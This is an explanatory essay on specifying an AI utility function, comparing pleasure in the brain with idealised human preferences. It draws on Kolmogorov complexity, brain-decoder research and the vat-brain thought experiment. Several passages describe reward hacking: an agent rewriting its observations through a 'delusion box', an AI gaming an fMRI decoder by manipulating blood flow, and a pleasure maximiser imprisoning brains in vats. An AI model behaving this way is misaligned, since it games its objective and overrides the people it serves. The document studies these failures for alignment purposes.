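# Specifying a utility function: pleasure in the brain compared with idealised human preferences

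## What it means to specify a utility function, and to call one simple

A utility function assigns a number to every possible history of the world, with higher numbers for the histories an agent prefers. An artificial intelligence that maximises a utility function takes the available action that it estimates will lead, on average, to the highest number. Its designers have to state the function exactly, because the system will optimise what they wrote down, even if they meant something else.

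Three candidates recur in the debate over which utility function to specify. A function over pleasure scores a history by the amount of pleasure minus displeasure in the brains it contains. A function over extrapolated happiness scores a history by what people would be happy about if they knew the relevant facts. A function over idealised preferences scores a history by what people would want if their information, reasoning and reflection were improved in a specified way.

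Whether pleasure is simpler to specify than what people would want on reflection depends a good deal on what "simple" means. Pleasure appeals to a programmer because it looks like a single physical quantity that someone could find in the brain once and write down, whereas the things people would want on reflection look like an endless list.

### Utility and reward

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out the usual framework. At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets an observation back. The interaction history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) records the actions and observations so far, and a utility function u maps each history to a number between 0 and 1. A discount function makes later steps count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest expected discounted sum of utilities, given its beliefs about the environment.

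A reinforcement learning agent is a special case. Its observation consists of ordinary sensory data and a number called the reward, and u(h) is the latest reward. Its utility therefore depends entirely on an input, which creates a problem that Hibbard takes from earlier work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Suppose the environment may contain a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. The agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, instead of some lower average r. If the agent gives probability P to the box existing, then going for the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). For r = 0.8, going for the box is better once P exceeds 5/6, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs, but the mechanism is clear. He compares the agent to laboratory rats that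 neglected food to work an electrode in their pleasure centres, a behaviour now known as wireheading.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the state of the world instead of from the signal the agent receives. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and then scores the states of that model. A plan to fake the observations then gains the agent nothing, because the model still represents the world as it was. Hibbard shows this for two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make the same distinction when they set aside agents whose only goal is expected reward and consider a goal system that "encodes value for states of affairs".

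Utility functions and reward functions differ mainly in what the number they assign depends on, and much less in their mathematics. *Utility versus Reward function* argues that the two are equivalent over a finite horizon. It also argues that over an infinite horizon, every bounded, discounted reward function has a matching bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions have no matching reward function.

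Neuroscientists also speak of "reward", which can be confused with a reward number inside the AI. An AI with a utility function over pleasure tries to produce pleasure in brains in the world. It doesn't need to feel pleasure itself, and increasing a number in its own circuits doesn't raise its utility unless those circuits meet the definition of a brain.

### Measuring the length of a definition

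An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it in a fixed programming language. This is the standard measure of how much information the object contains. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A loop that prints "1" ten thousand times will produce it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number of repetitions, which takes about 14 bits to write here.

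If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times and write down the results, the best available program for printing them is almost certainly one that contains the whole string. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, but a short program can generate them forever.

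The measure applies to functions as well as strings. The complexity of a utility function is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of a history and returns that history's utility.

Changing the programming language changes the figure, but only by a limited amount. Anyone with a Java program can run it in LISP by putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it, so the LISP figure exceeds the Java figure by at most the length of that compiler, whatever the object. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, concedes that this constant "may be large" and adds that it stops mattering for long enough strings. But a utility function has a fixed length, so the constant may still matter. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a single value is not very meaningful on its own. If one definition came out at 5,000 bits and another at 6,000, a change of language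 could reverse the order. It probably would not reverse a gap of billions of bits, so long as neither language had the answer built in.

That proviso rules out reducing the pleasure function to one word by inventing a language with a primitive command PLEASURE. The compiler that translates the command for an ordinary computer would have to contain the whole definition. Similarly, "maximise pleasure" is only two words long in English because human readers already know what pleasure is.

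Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program outputs the right value for every string. Any program that produces a string sets an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no general method can confirm that there isn't a shorter one. So someone can prove that a utility function is simple by writing a short program for it, but has to argue indirectly that one is complex. Some critics reject the measure itself. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function which many different programs compute is simple in a way that the length of the shortest program does not measure.

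### When the program may read a person

Relative complexity, which textbooks call conditional complexity and write K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object x when given some data y, not counting the length of y. The earlier coin-toss string has a plain complexity of about 10,000 bits, but its complexity relative to a copy of itself is only a few bits, enough for an instruction to copy the input. As Bédard points out, extra data can never add more than a constant to the length, because a program can ignore the data.

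A program that specifies someone's idealised preferences can be much shorter if it may read b, a complete scan of that person's brain. Roughly, it could simulate the person, give them the relevant facts and time to reflect, describe a history of the world, ask how good it is, and return the answer as a number. The program has to specify how to run the simulation, what counts as adequate reflection, how to ask the question and how to interpret the reply. It doesn't have to mention friendship, music or anything else the person cares about, because b already contains that information.

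Without the scan, the program has to carry it along. For a utility function U the bound is

K(U) ≤ K(b) + K(U|b) + a constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the scan compresses to 10¹⁵ bits and the procedure takes a million. To specify the same function, a program that can read the person needs at most a million bits, and one that cannot needs at most about 10¹⁵. The person's considered ratings may depend on very little of what the scan records. In that case a much shorter program exists, whether or not anyone can write it.

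A direct specification states in full what is valuable, without consulting people. An indirect specification refers to people and gives a procedure for working out the utility function from them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line example, defining the utility of a world as how good the writer would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he took to be the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

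Comparisons between definitions of pleasure and preferences are misleading unless both definitions can use the same information, so either both should be able to use a brain scan or neither should. A scan may make pleasure easier to define too, since a program could pick out the relevant states from an example instead of describing them from scratch.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), an essay against one-line goals for powerful AI, one commenter objected that "absolute complexity is not relative complexity", because a machine that understands language already has most of the information it needs to follow instructions about morality, which leaves its designers little to add. Another commenter replied that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it. These remarks can both be true, since the machine's knowledge of people can supply the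 data, but the designers still have to specify which part of that knowledge it should maximise.

### Four costs under one word

Someone who calls a utility function simple may mean that its definition is short, that a designer could easily come up with it, that it takes little computation to evaluate, or that its terms are easy to match to physical things. A function can be very simple in one of these senses and far from simple in another.

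Short definitions can be very hard to find. There are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different strings of 200 bits, so a definition that fits into 25 characters of text might never be found, and a designer who came across it would still need some way to recognise it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* distinguishes between whether a short definition exists and whether anyone knows it. Its author says that his utility function probably lacks a simple specification and that, even if it has one, he does not know it.

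A utility function can have a short definition and still be hard to compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a proposal of Christiano's in which the utility function is whatever a mathematical model of one human brain would settle on after centuries of reflection. It compares this to the definition "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which takes one line, although writing out the number itself would take about 10³⁰ bits. The hope is that a capable AI could approximate the result of the reflection without running the whole process, much as mathematicians estimate how many primes lie below a bound without counting them. A pleasure function, by contrast, could well be easy to compute once someone has a working detector, with all the difficulty in making the detector.

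The detector belongs to the last of the four difficulties, and Hibbard's framework shows why it is hard to avoid. He distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as with chess, they can program in a model of it and define the utility function directly in terms of that model. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a function. The physical world falls in between. The AI has to learn its model, and nobody knows in advance what the parts of that model will look like, so the designers can only supply specifications, such as text, images, equations or almost anything else, for the AI to match against structures in the model it learns. Hibbard lists human happiness among the things a designer might specify this way. If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

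It may also match the wrong thing. Muehlhauser and Helm consider how an AI given the same English instruction, to maximise pleasure, might act under two definitions of pleasure. If pleasure means the activity that certain regions of the human brain add to a sensation, the AI might rebuild people so that lying motionless on the ground is bliss. If it means anything that functions as a reward signal, the AI might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each maximising its own reward signal.

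### The complexity of value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known claim about the length of a good utility function in *Complexity of value*. He says that if an AI is to do the right things "without further looking at humans", its utility function must contain a large amount of data, in the Kolmogorov sense, and that an AI that pursues something simple will not do acceptably well. He also says there is "no simple and non-meta solution". A short indirect specification is not a counterexample, because it sends the AI back to people for the content of its values. A short direct definition of pleasure would be a counterexample if it led to a good future.

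Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three propositions.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what people want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. An example is an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms receiving high rewards. After corrections it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more corrections, a person in a perfect virtual reality. The instructor explains that relationships ought to be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer contains something that the earlier answers did not imply.

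Incompressibility is the claim that no principle shortens the list of human values, and that no simple instruction would happen to produce a good outcome in some other way. Yudkowsky expects this in advance because short programs are scarce. He notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. This figure is very cautious, because ten bytes are 80 bits and the true share is therefore below one in 10²⁴. The count is for strings drawn at random, and whether human values resemble such strings is open to dispute.

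Fragility concerns the effect of errors in the definition. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a definition that includes everything about a life well lived except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. Fragility does not follow from the other two claims, since a long definition could in principle lose only a little value with each missing byte.

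Yudkowsky also adds a condition about computation. Suppose a Turing machine with only 100 states could identify human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. The program would be short, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would wrong the beings it created and discarded. His final wording of the thesis therefore covers discovery and computation as well as length. He states it relative to "viable and acceptable" ways of developing AI, and asks for a specification that people can reliably know to be right.

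### A simple goal and a simple result

Maximising a complex utility function can produce a monotonous universe. Wei Dai showed this in 2010, in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, by imagining an alien who has every value of a typical human being and also wants to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. This desire outweighs his other values by orders of magnitude, but while he can't fulfil it, he lives much as people do. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI fills the universe with hedonium, although the utility function it maximises is at least as complex as a human being's.

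Dai suspects that something like this could be true of people, though he is unsure and offers it as a possibility to investigate. Most human desires stop growing once a person has enough, and perhaps only a few would go on absorbing resources on the scale of a galaxy. Those few would then shape most of the future, so designers might capture nearly all of what people want by writing down only those desires by hand.

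The inference also fails in the other direction, since a short goal can have an intricate result. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky criticises the proposal to have a superintelligence maximise complexity. That goal takes one word to name, but a universe that scored highly on it would not be uniform, and it might contain nothing that anyone values.

Dai's suggestion assumes, as he says himself, that values add together. If the worth of a future is pleasure plus freedom, and only pleasure keeps growing with resources, then leaving out freedom loses little of that worth. But if the worth is pleasure multiplied by freedom, a future without freedom is worth nothing however much pleasure it contains, so the short list has to include freedom.

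## A utility function over pleasure in the brain

The argument for a utility function over pleasure is that a program able to recognise pleasure in a brain can ignore its cause, so it needs no entry for chess, gossip or warm baths. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham took a similar view of value. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Hedonism*, he seems to have thought that only a pleasure's intensity and duration determine how good it is in itself, which makes the simple game of push-pin worth as much as poetry if people enjoy both equally.

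Neuroscience offers some support. The review *Pleasure systems in the brain* (2015) reports that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits in the human brain, which it says suggests a "common neural currency". It attributes pleasure itself to a small set of sites called hedonic hotspots. If evolution produced one mechanism that responds to things as different as sugar and jokes, a programmer has to describe only that mechanism. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can then say that human values look complicated only because so many things trigger the same response.

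### The definition in four steps

Written out, the utility of a history h is

U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ v(H(sᵢ(t))) dt.

Here i runs over all the minds in the history, and sᵢ(t) is the physical state of mind i at time t. H gives the mind's hedonic state, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant things are for it, and v turns that state into a number, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. The integral adds up these numbers over each mind's life, and the sum adds the totals for all the minds.

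A program for U therefore has to find the minds, read their hedonic states, assign numbers to those states, and count and add. The shortest such program is at most about as long as the shortest code for those four jobs combined. The common-currency argument is only about reading hedonic states, so even if it is entirely right, the other three jobs could still require a lot of information.

### Finding the minds

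The program starts from a physical description of the world in which nothing is labelled a mind. It has to identify which collections of matter have experiences, and where one mind ends and another begins. If the only candidates were healthy adult humans, designers could supply some brain scans and tell the program to look for anything similar. But they also have to specify how similar a thing must be, and in what respects.

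Even in humans, it can be hard to tell whether someone is experiencing pleasure. *Can they Feel?*, a paper on patients who may be aware without being able to show it, discusses infants born with anencephaly, who lack most of the upper brain. Research on these infants and on animals suggests that the brainstem alone can generate rudimentary reactions to pleasant stimuli. These reactions may occur without conscious enjoyment, and a scan of a healthy adult cannot show whether they do.

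Artificial minds make it harder to say whose pleasure counts. Suppose we start with a complex AI whose pleasures we think are worth having, and gradually strip out its memory, intelligence and abilities until all that remains is a loop that adds one to a stored number. Either its pleasure stopped counting at some point or it counted for less and less along the way. People can leave this vague in ordinary life because they rarely meet the intermediate cases. An AI that maximises pleasure would seek them out, because it could produce the most pleasure with its resources by running the least demanding system that still qualifies as a mind. It might end up with the trillions of tiny minds that Muehlhauser and Helm describe.

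### Two theories of what the program should read

To read a hedonic state, the program needs an account of what makes a state pleasant. On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a distinctive feeling, or a feature that all pleasant feelings share. On the attitudinal theory, pleasure is an attitude, such as liking an experience while having it.

In the simplest version of the felt-quality theory, as *Hedonism* describes it, pleasure is a single unanalysable sensation, in the same general category as a taste. The programmer would then have only one thing to detect, but it would have no parts for the code to describe. The programmer would instead have to find the physical state that accompanies the feeling in humans, and assume that the two also go together in every mind an AI might build.

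There are also reasons to doubt the felt-quality theory. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared refined intellectual and emotional pleasures with coarse bodily ones and could find no quality in common. *Hedonism* adds the example of an imaginary creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but isn't attracted to it, and has the feeling of pain but isn't bothered by it. It seems wrong to say that this creature is enjoying itself or suffering, yet the theory seems to imply that it is.

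Felt-quality theorists can use brain research to reply to Sidgwick, since introspection might miss a common quality that shows up in the circuitry. But a common circuit could just as well produce a common attitude, so the evidence does not favour either theory. The objection that a creature could have the feeling and be indifferent to it is harder to answer, and it matters in practice for AI. If designers define pleasure by a feeling, and that feeling can occur in beings that don't care about it, the AI may fill the universe with such beings.

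Attitudinal theories avoid this problem. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, read Sidgwick as saying that an experience is pleasant if the person likes it for its other, non-hedonic qualities. Derek Parfit held that what all pains have in common is that people don't want them while feeling them, and that a pain is worse the more unwanted it is.

A program built on this theory has to find a person's likes and dislikes and work out what they are directed at. Someone drinking bitter coffee may like the taste, or may dislike it but be glad that it keeps them awake. To tell these apart, the program must interpret part of the content of the person's mind, and preferences looked complicated because they required this kind of interpretation. This is still easier than finding out what someone would want on reflection, because it involves only attitudes the person already has towards present experience.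 But if the attitudinal theory is right, a definition of pleasure is partly a definition of a kind of preference, and the two proposals differ less in length.

### Liking, wanting and the hotspots

Neuroscientists measure pleasure without settling what it is. Rats can't describe their feelings, so researchers infer "liking", or pleasure itself, from their facial movements. A rat that tastes something sweet relaxes its face and moves its tongue and mouth rhythmically. Researchers distinguish liking from "wanting", the motivation to get something, which they can measure by how hard an animal works for it. *The Affective Core of Emotion* (Kringelbach and Berridge, 2017) treats wanting, liking and learning as separable mechanisms that the same brain networks carry out.

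Liking and wanting usually occur together, but experimenters can separate them. Mice with raised levels of the signalling chemical dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show stronger liking reactions when they eat it. Opioids affect liking more directly. Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023) recount in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* that injections of opioid-like drugs into a hotspot strengthen liking reactions, while the same injections into neighbouring "coldspots" suppress them. The hotspots make up only about a tenth of the structures that contain them.

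The rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains with an electrode clearly wanted the stimulation, but they may not have enjoyed it. An AI that measured pleasure by how hard a creature works for something could fill the world with creatures that intensely crave something they never enjoy.

The program could look for activity in the hotspots, but they play different roles in pleasure. According to *Can they Feel?*, activating the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, is enough to increase liking, but damage there may reduce the pleasure of rewards only slightly. The ventral pallidum, next to it in the same circuit, is the only hotspot where damage abolishes normal sensory pleasure in rodents. Activity in other areas rises and falls with pleasure, though nobody has shown that those areas help to cause it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the loss of pleasure,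 suggests that this tracking of pleasure may be most developed in the human orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. A programmer therefore has to choose between areas that can cause pleasure, areas that are necessary for it, and areas whose activity tracks how pleasant people find things.

Human evidence for the opioid account is patchier. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. It reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of reward such as money, and it reduced brain activity when the reward arrived but not while they were anticipating it. This roughly fits the view that opioids matter more for liking than for wanting.

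The evidence from music fits less neatly with a single mechanism for pleasure. *On joy and sorrow*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging during emotional music, found no reliable activation of the nucleus accumbens for pleasant music, although several individual studies had reported it. The structure's small size may explain this. *The pleasurable urge to move to music* discusses people with musical anhedonia, who get little pleasure from music but still enjoy things like food and sex, and infers that people have distinct hedonic responses for different sources. But a single mechanism poorly connected to the areas that process music would produce the same symptoms, and some researchers do think of the condition as a disorder of connectivity.

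### Brain signatures of pleasure

A newer method is to look for a pattern across many parts of the brain instead of a single site. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels. A statistical model gives each voxel a weight, so that the weighted pattern distinguishes pleasant states from others. Researchers call the set of weights a signature, or a decoder.

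Kragel and colleagues trained such a model on 28 earlier studies with 494 participants. Ten of the studies, with 224 people, involved pleasure from music, pictures of food, erotic images, money or social contact. The team included the other 18, which involved pain, negative emotion or mental effort, so that the model would not simply detect anything striking. They restricted the model to areas known to contain hotspots and the areas connected with them, and tested it on four further studies.

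The results are reported as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen scan from the more pleasant condition scores higher than a randomly chosen scan from the other condition. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

| Comparison | People | AUROC | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant drink and neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 | 0.033 and −0.003 |
| Humorous captions and descriptive captions | 24 | 0.82 | 0.137 and 0.118 |
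| Cue for a $5 reward and cue for $1 | 26 | 0.68 | 0.043 and 0.022 |
| Winning money and losing money | 26 | 0.68 | 0.044 and 0.029 |

The humour result is impressive, since no training study involved jokes. The taste result is based on only 13 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team predicted the weak results for money, because feedback about small sums changes how much reward people expect without giving them much pleasure. A separate signature for monetary reward distinguished gains from losses with an AUROC of 0.85 but did not detect pleasure.

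In about 20 participants, the opioid blocker naloxone reduced pleasure in erotic images and the signature's response to them by similar amounts. The signature's weights also tend to be larger where the gene for one opioid receptor is more active, but this relationship is weak, with a simple correlation of only 0.07.

Some results complicate a simple definition. When Kragel and colleagues replaced the weights in each region with their average, the signature no longer responded more to pleasure than to the control conditions, so the differences in weights within regions matter. When they used only the regions with supposed hotspots, the AUROC for humour fell by 0.33, to chance. Detecting the pleasure of a joke seems to require parts of the prefrontal cortex that aren't needed to detect the pleasure of a drink. The researchers also warn that a pattern common to several pleasures doesn't show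 that pleasure is undifferentiated, because they trained the model to find what the pleasures had in common.

Other teams have found both common and specific patterns. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, 2024) scanned 58 people and built one model for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was, and another for its intensity. Both models made significant predictions in a separate sample of 62. Čeko, Kragel and Woo (*Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, 2022) exposed 55 people to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant pictures and unpleasant sounds. They identified one pattern that tracked unpleasantness across all four types and others that tracked it for only one.

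Decoders can also fail in ways that would matter a great deal if an AI maximised their output. *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023) presents a signature that distinguishes rewarding from negative feedback with 92% accuracy. It also responds positively when people look at faces with negative expressions, perhaps because it picks up interest in information. In the four largest datasets in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, with 730 people, the output of a decoder for negative emotion rose as expected when people saw upsetting material, then rose slightly further when they reinterpreted the material to make themselves feel better. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* describes decoders trained on people watching videos, which performed poorly when the unpleasant stimulus was heat. One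 recovered when the researchers left out the brain's visual network, which suggests that part of what it had learned was about watching videos.

### A correlate or a definition

The signature is short enough to write down. Kragel and colleagues uploaded theirs to a public archive of brain maps in 2024. A map with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each would take 1.6 million bits, far fewer than a complete scan of a brain. If such a map counted as a definition of pleasure, the case for simplicity would be strong.

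But researchers build decoders to predict something else, usually what people report. Of the ten pleasure studies behind Kragel's signature, five had checked that participants felt good by asking them, three had asked how appetising or attractive the stimuli were, and two had used money cues, on the assumption that these usually feel good. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* fitted its decoder to standard ratings of 60 pictures rather than to the feelings of the 20 people in the scanner. In a project on money, social media, music and happy memories, summarised in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events*, 53 young adults rated how much they wanted to have each experience again, which is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking.

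Recent work has the same dependence. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) tests a decoder for electrical activity at the scalp on people whose data was not used to train it. In one dataset, 123 people watched 28 videos, and a response counted as "high valence" if it was rated above 3.0 and "low" if it was rated exactly 3.0. In another dataset, which used a nine-point scale, the researchers discarded responses exactly on the cut-off. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but as a definition of pleasure they would put the boundary wherever someone happened to divide the rating scale.

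When a decoder's output conflicts with a person's sincere report, researchers normally conclude that the decoder is wrong. This strongly suggests that they don't take "pleasure" to mean the decoder's output.

The arithmetic of the signature gives another reason for caution. Kragel and colleagues score a scan by cosine similarity, which for weights w and activity x is

(w · x) / (‖w‖ ‖x‖).

Multiplying all the activity by ten leaves this score unchanged because the factor cancels, so the score measures the shape of the pattern but not its overall strength. The highest average in the four tests was 0.137. An AI told to maximise the score would aim for the highest possible value, 1, which a brain would reach if its pattern of activity exactly matched the weights. Nobody knows what it would be like to have such a brain, or whether a living brain could be in that state. Since fMRI measures blood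 oxygen, the AI might also be able to produce the right image by manipulating blood flow.

A defender of the simple definition can point to the history of temperature. Early thermometers were imperfect guides to what people called hot and cold, but physicists later found the underlying quantity, the average energy of molecular motion. Their definition is short, applies to things nobody can touch, and corrects people's judgements about what is hot. Pleasure may turn out to have a similarly short definition, with today's decoders playing the role of early thermometers. If so, the length of a decoder's description is a poor guide to the length of the final definition.

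This is a reasonable hope, but someone has to find the underlying quantity before an AI can maximise it. "Opioid activity in a ventral pallidum", "a mind that likes its present experience" and "a learning system in a state that it acts to prolong" may pick out many of the same moments in the lives of mammals. But an AI making hedonium would produce slabs of brain tissue under the first rule, appreciative minds under the second and very small programs under the third. We can't choose between these rules by pointing at existing humans and animals, because nature contains no hedonium.

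### Johnson's proposal

Michael Edward Johnson, who directed the Qualia Research Institute, thinks the underlying quantity exists and has an exact mathematical description. He argued in 2015 that if pleasure is a core part of what people value, an exact definition of it could drastically simplify both choosing what an AI should maximise and giving the AI that goal. More modestly, he suggested that even if people value much besides pleasure, designers could ask an AI how much pleasure a plan would leave in the world and treat a steep fall as a warning.

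Johnson's candidate is symmetry. He assumes that a mathematical object can represent everything about how an experience feels, and proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. Mathematicians can describe symmetry precisely, so the last line of the definition could be very short.

The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Its supporters point to music, where notes with frequencies in simple ratios tend to sound pleasant together, and they propose to look for similar harmony in brain activity. One objection is that dreamless sleep and many epileptic seizures involve unusually synchronised activity but aren't blissful. Johnson can answer that the symmetry belongs to the experience, not the electrical activity. But the program would then need a rule for getting from a physical system to the mathematical object that represents its experience. Nobody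 has that rule, and it might be enormously long. Johnson also expected happiness to depend heavily on low-level details of how a system works, which is hard to reconcile with a short program that runs on any physical description.

In one rival proposal, Kringelbach and Berridge link well-being to metastability, roughly the tendency of brain regions to move in and out of step with one another. A brain with the best amount of metastability need not be especially symmetrical. Researchers would presumably judge either idea by checking it against people's reports, at least at first.

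### Putting a number on a pleasure

Even if the program can distinguish pleasant states from unpleasant ones, it still has to measure how pleasant or unpleasant each state is, on a single scale that works for every mind.

Kragel's scores cannot serve as a utility function as they stand. The average score was 0.118 for plain descriptive captions and 0.033 for the pleasant drink. If these were amounts of pleasure, captioning a cartoon without a joke would be more than three times as enjoyable as a drink people like, and losing money would be nearly as good as the drink. The team did not claim this. The studies used different scanners, tasks and baselines, and the scores are useful for comparing conditions within a study. A utility function must also allow comparisons between studies, people and species.

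The problem is clearest for a computer. If a program stores its level of pleasure as a number in memory, an AI can change a 10 to a 100 in an instant. Few people would say that the program now enjoys itself ten times as much, but it is much less clear what measure they would use instead. If intensity depends on how strongly a state influences behaviour, a simple creature with only one drive may feel more pleasure than any human. If it depends on the number of neurons involved, the AI should build bigger brains. If each mind's scale runs from its own worst to its own best, a mouse at its happiest equals a person at theirs. Each rule is easy to write, but an AI would build a very different world under each one.

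Pleasure and displeasure may not belong on one scale either. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* reports both separate and combined coding of pleasant and unpleasant smells in the brain's olfactory and ventral prefrontal areas. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* distinguishes circuits that convert all kinds of stimuli into a common positive or negative form from circuits that connect each stimulus to its own response. Decoders for pain and negative emotion also failed to identify pleasure in Kragel's tests. A program might therefore need one detector for pleasure, another for displeasure, and a rule for weighing one against the other. Brain scans don't contain that rule, which would determine whether an hour of delight makes up for a minute of agony.

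Hedonists disagree about what the number should depend on. John Stuart Mill added quality to Bentham's intensity and duration, so that an intellectual pleasure is worth more than a bodily one of equal strength and length. His version requires the definition to include the information needed to rank kinds of pleasure. Fred Feldman has described versions in which a pleasure's value depends on whether what the person is pleased about is true, or deserves their pleasure. To apply those, the program needs information from outside the brain. *Hedonism* notes that critics doubt such theories are still hedonism. They avoid unattractive results of the plain version by making the definition longer.

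### Counting and adding

Adding up pleasure is easy in ordinary cases, but the program has to do it for every history an AI might bring about, including some very strange ones.

Before a program could count pleasure, its designer would have to decide how to count exact copies of a mind. If one computer runs a blissful mind and a second runs an exact copy in perfect step with it, there may be twice as much pleasure or the same pleasure in two places. If duplicates count twice, we could double the pleasure by slowly splitting a computer's thick wires lengthwise until there are two thin computers. The pleasure would double at some stage of the splitting, although nothing in the calculation changed. If duplicates don't count, an AI that has made one perfectly happy mind gains nothing by making an identical one, so it has to vary each new mind slightly. Nick Bostrom has written about cases of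 this kind.

The designer also has to choose whether the AI maximises total or average pleasure. Ten people with 8 units of pleasure each have a total of 80. Adding ten people with 2 units each raises the total to 100 but lowers the average from 8 to 5. An AI that maximises the total will create the extra people, while one that maximises the average will not. Either rule takes one line of code, so a choice with a large effect on the result hardly changes the length of the program.

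Hibbard's framework also requires utilities between 0 and 1, and a total can be any size. One way to squeeze a total P into that range is

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−P/k)),

where k is a constant that the designer picks. This changes how the AI gambles. Suppose it can be sure of a total of 5k, or can take a risk that will bring either 10k or nothing. An AI that maximised the plain total would accept up to a 50% chance of nothing. With the squeezed version, it refuses if that chance is above about 1.3%, because u is already 0.993 at 5k and has little room to rise.

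Utilitarians have long argued about such questions without producing a definition that someone could code. This may be because the questions are very hard. It may also be because hardly anyone needed an answer until recently, since a person deciding where to give money doesn't need a theory of duplicates, and because some of the puzzles are fairly new. Further work could therefore go faster than past progress suggests.

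Infinite worlds may be the hardest case. Suppose there are infinitely many people with one unit of pleasure and infinitely many with one unit of displeasure. If we count them alternately, the running total never goes above 1. If we count two happy people for every unhappy one, the total grows without limit, although we're counting the same people. A sum over an infinite population can depend on the order of counting, and the physical description doesn't specify one. In an infinite universe where everyone is happy, the total is infinite whatever the AI does, so adding more happy people cannot increase it.

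Designers can get finite totals by giving less weight to pleasure that is further away in time, and also in space if the universe is infinitely large. They then have to choose a starting point and a rate. At 1% a year, a pleasure a thousand years from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same pleasure today.

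## The brain in a vat, and what it shows

The vat-brain case is a prediction about what a powerful AI would do if its designers overcame all these difficulties and their program measured pleasure correctly. The AI would remove brains from people's bodies, or grow new ones, and keep them alive in tanks. It would stimulate each brain to feel as much pleasure as possible for as long as it lasted. The brains would perceive nothing, meet nobody and do nothing. They really would be in bliss, and the AI would have followed its instructions correctly.

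Critics of hedonism use the case to argue against giving an AI a utility function over pleasure alone. Such an AI will produce as much pleasure as its resources allow. Isolated, stimulated brains yield more pleasure for the same resources than human lives do, so the AI will make these brains instead. The critics think a future full of them would be terrible, or at least far worse than other futures the AI could have brought about. A hedonist can deny that vats are such an efficient way to produce pleasure, or accept that they are and deny that the result is bad.

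### Three similar cases

The tanks come from a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that in his 1989 version, users forget having plugged in, and friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. The vat case differs from Nozick's because the AI doesn't let people choose, and it gives them only pleasure instead of what seems like a full life.

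The AI in the vat case changes the world and leaves its own inputs alone, so it does not wirehead as Hibbard's agent does with the delusion box. Hibbard's remedy of scoring the state of the world therefore does not prevent the vats. "Wireheading" also means electrically stimulating a person's pleasure centres, and in that sense the vat brains are wireheads.

Hedonium does not have to contain anything like a brain, so a sceptic can doubt that it would feel anything. The vat case avoids this doubt because it uses a brain, which everyone agrees can feel pleasure.

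### Why a powerful AI would choose vats

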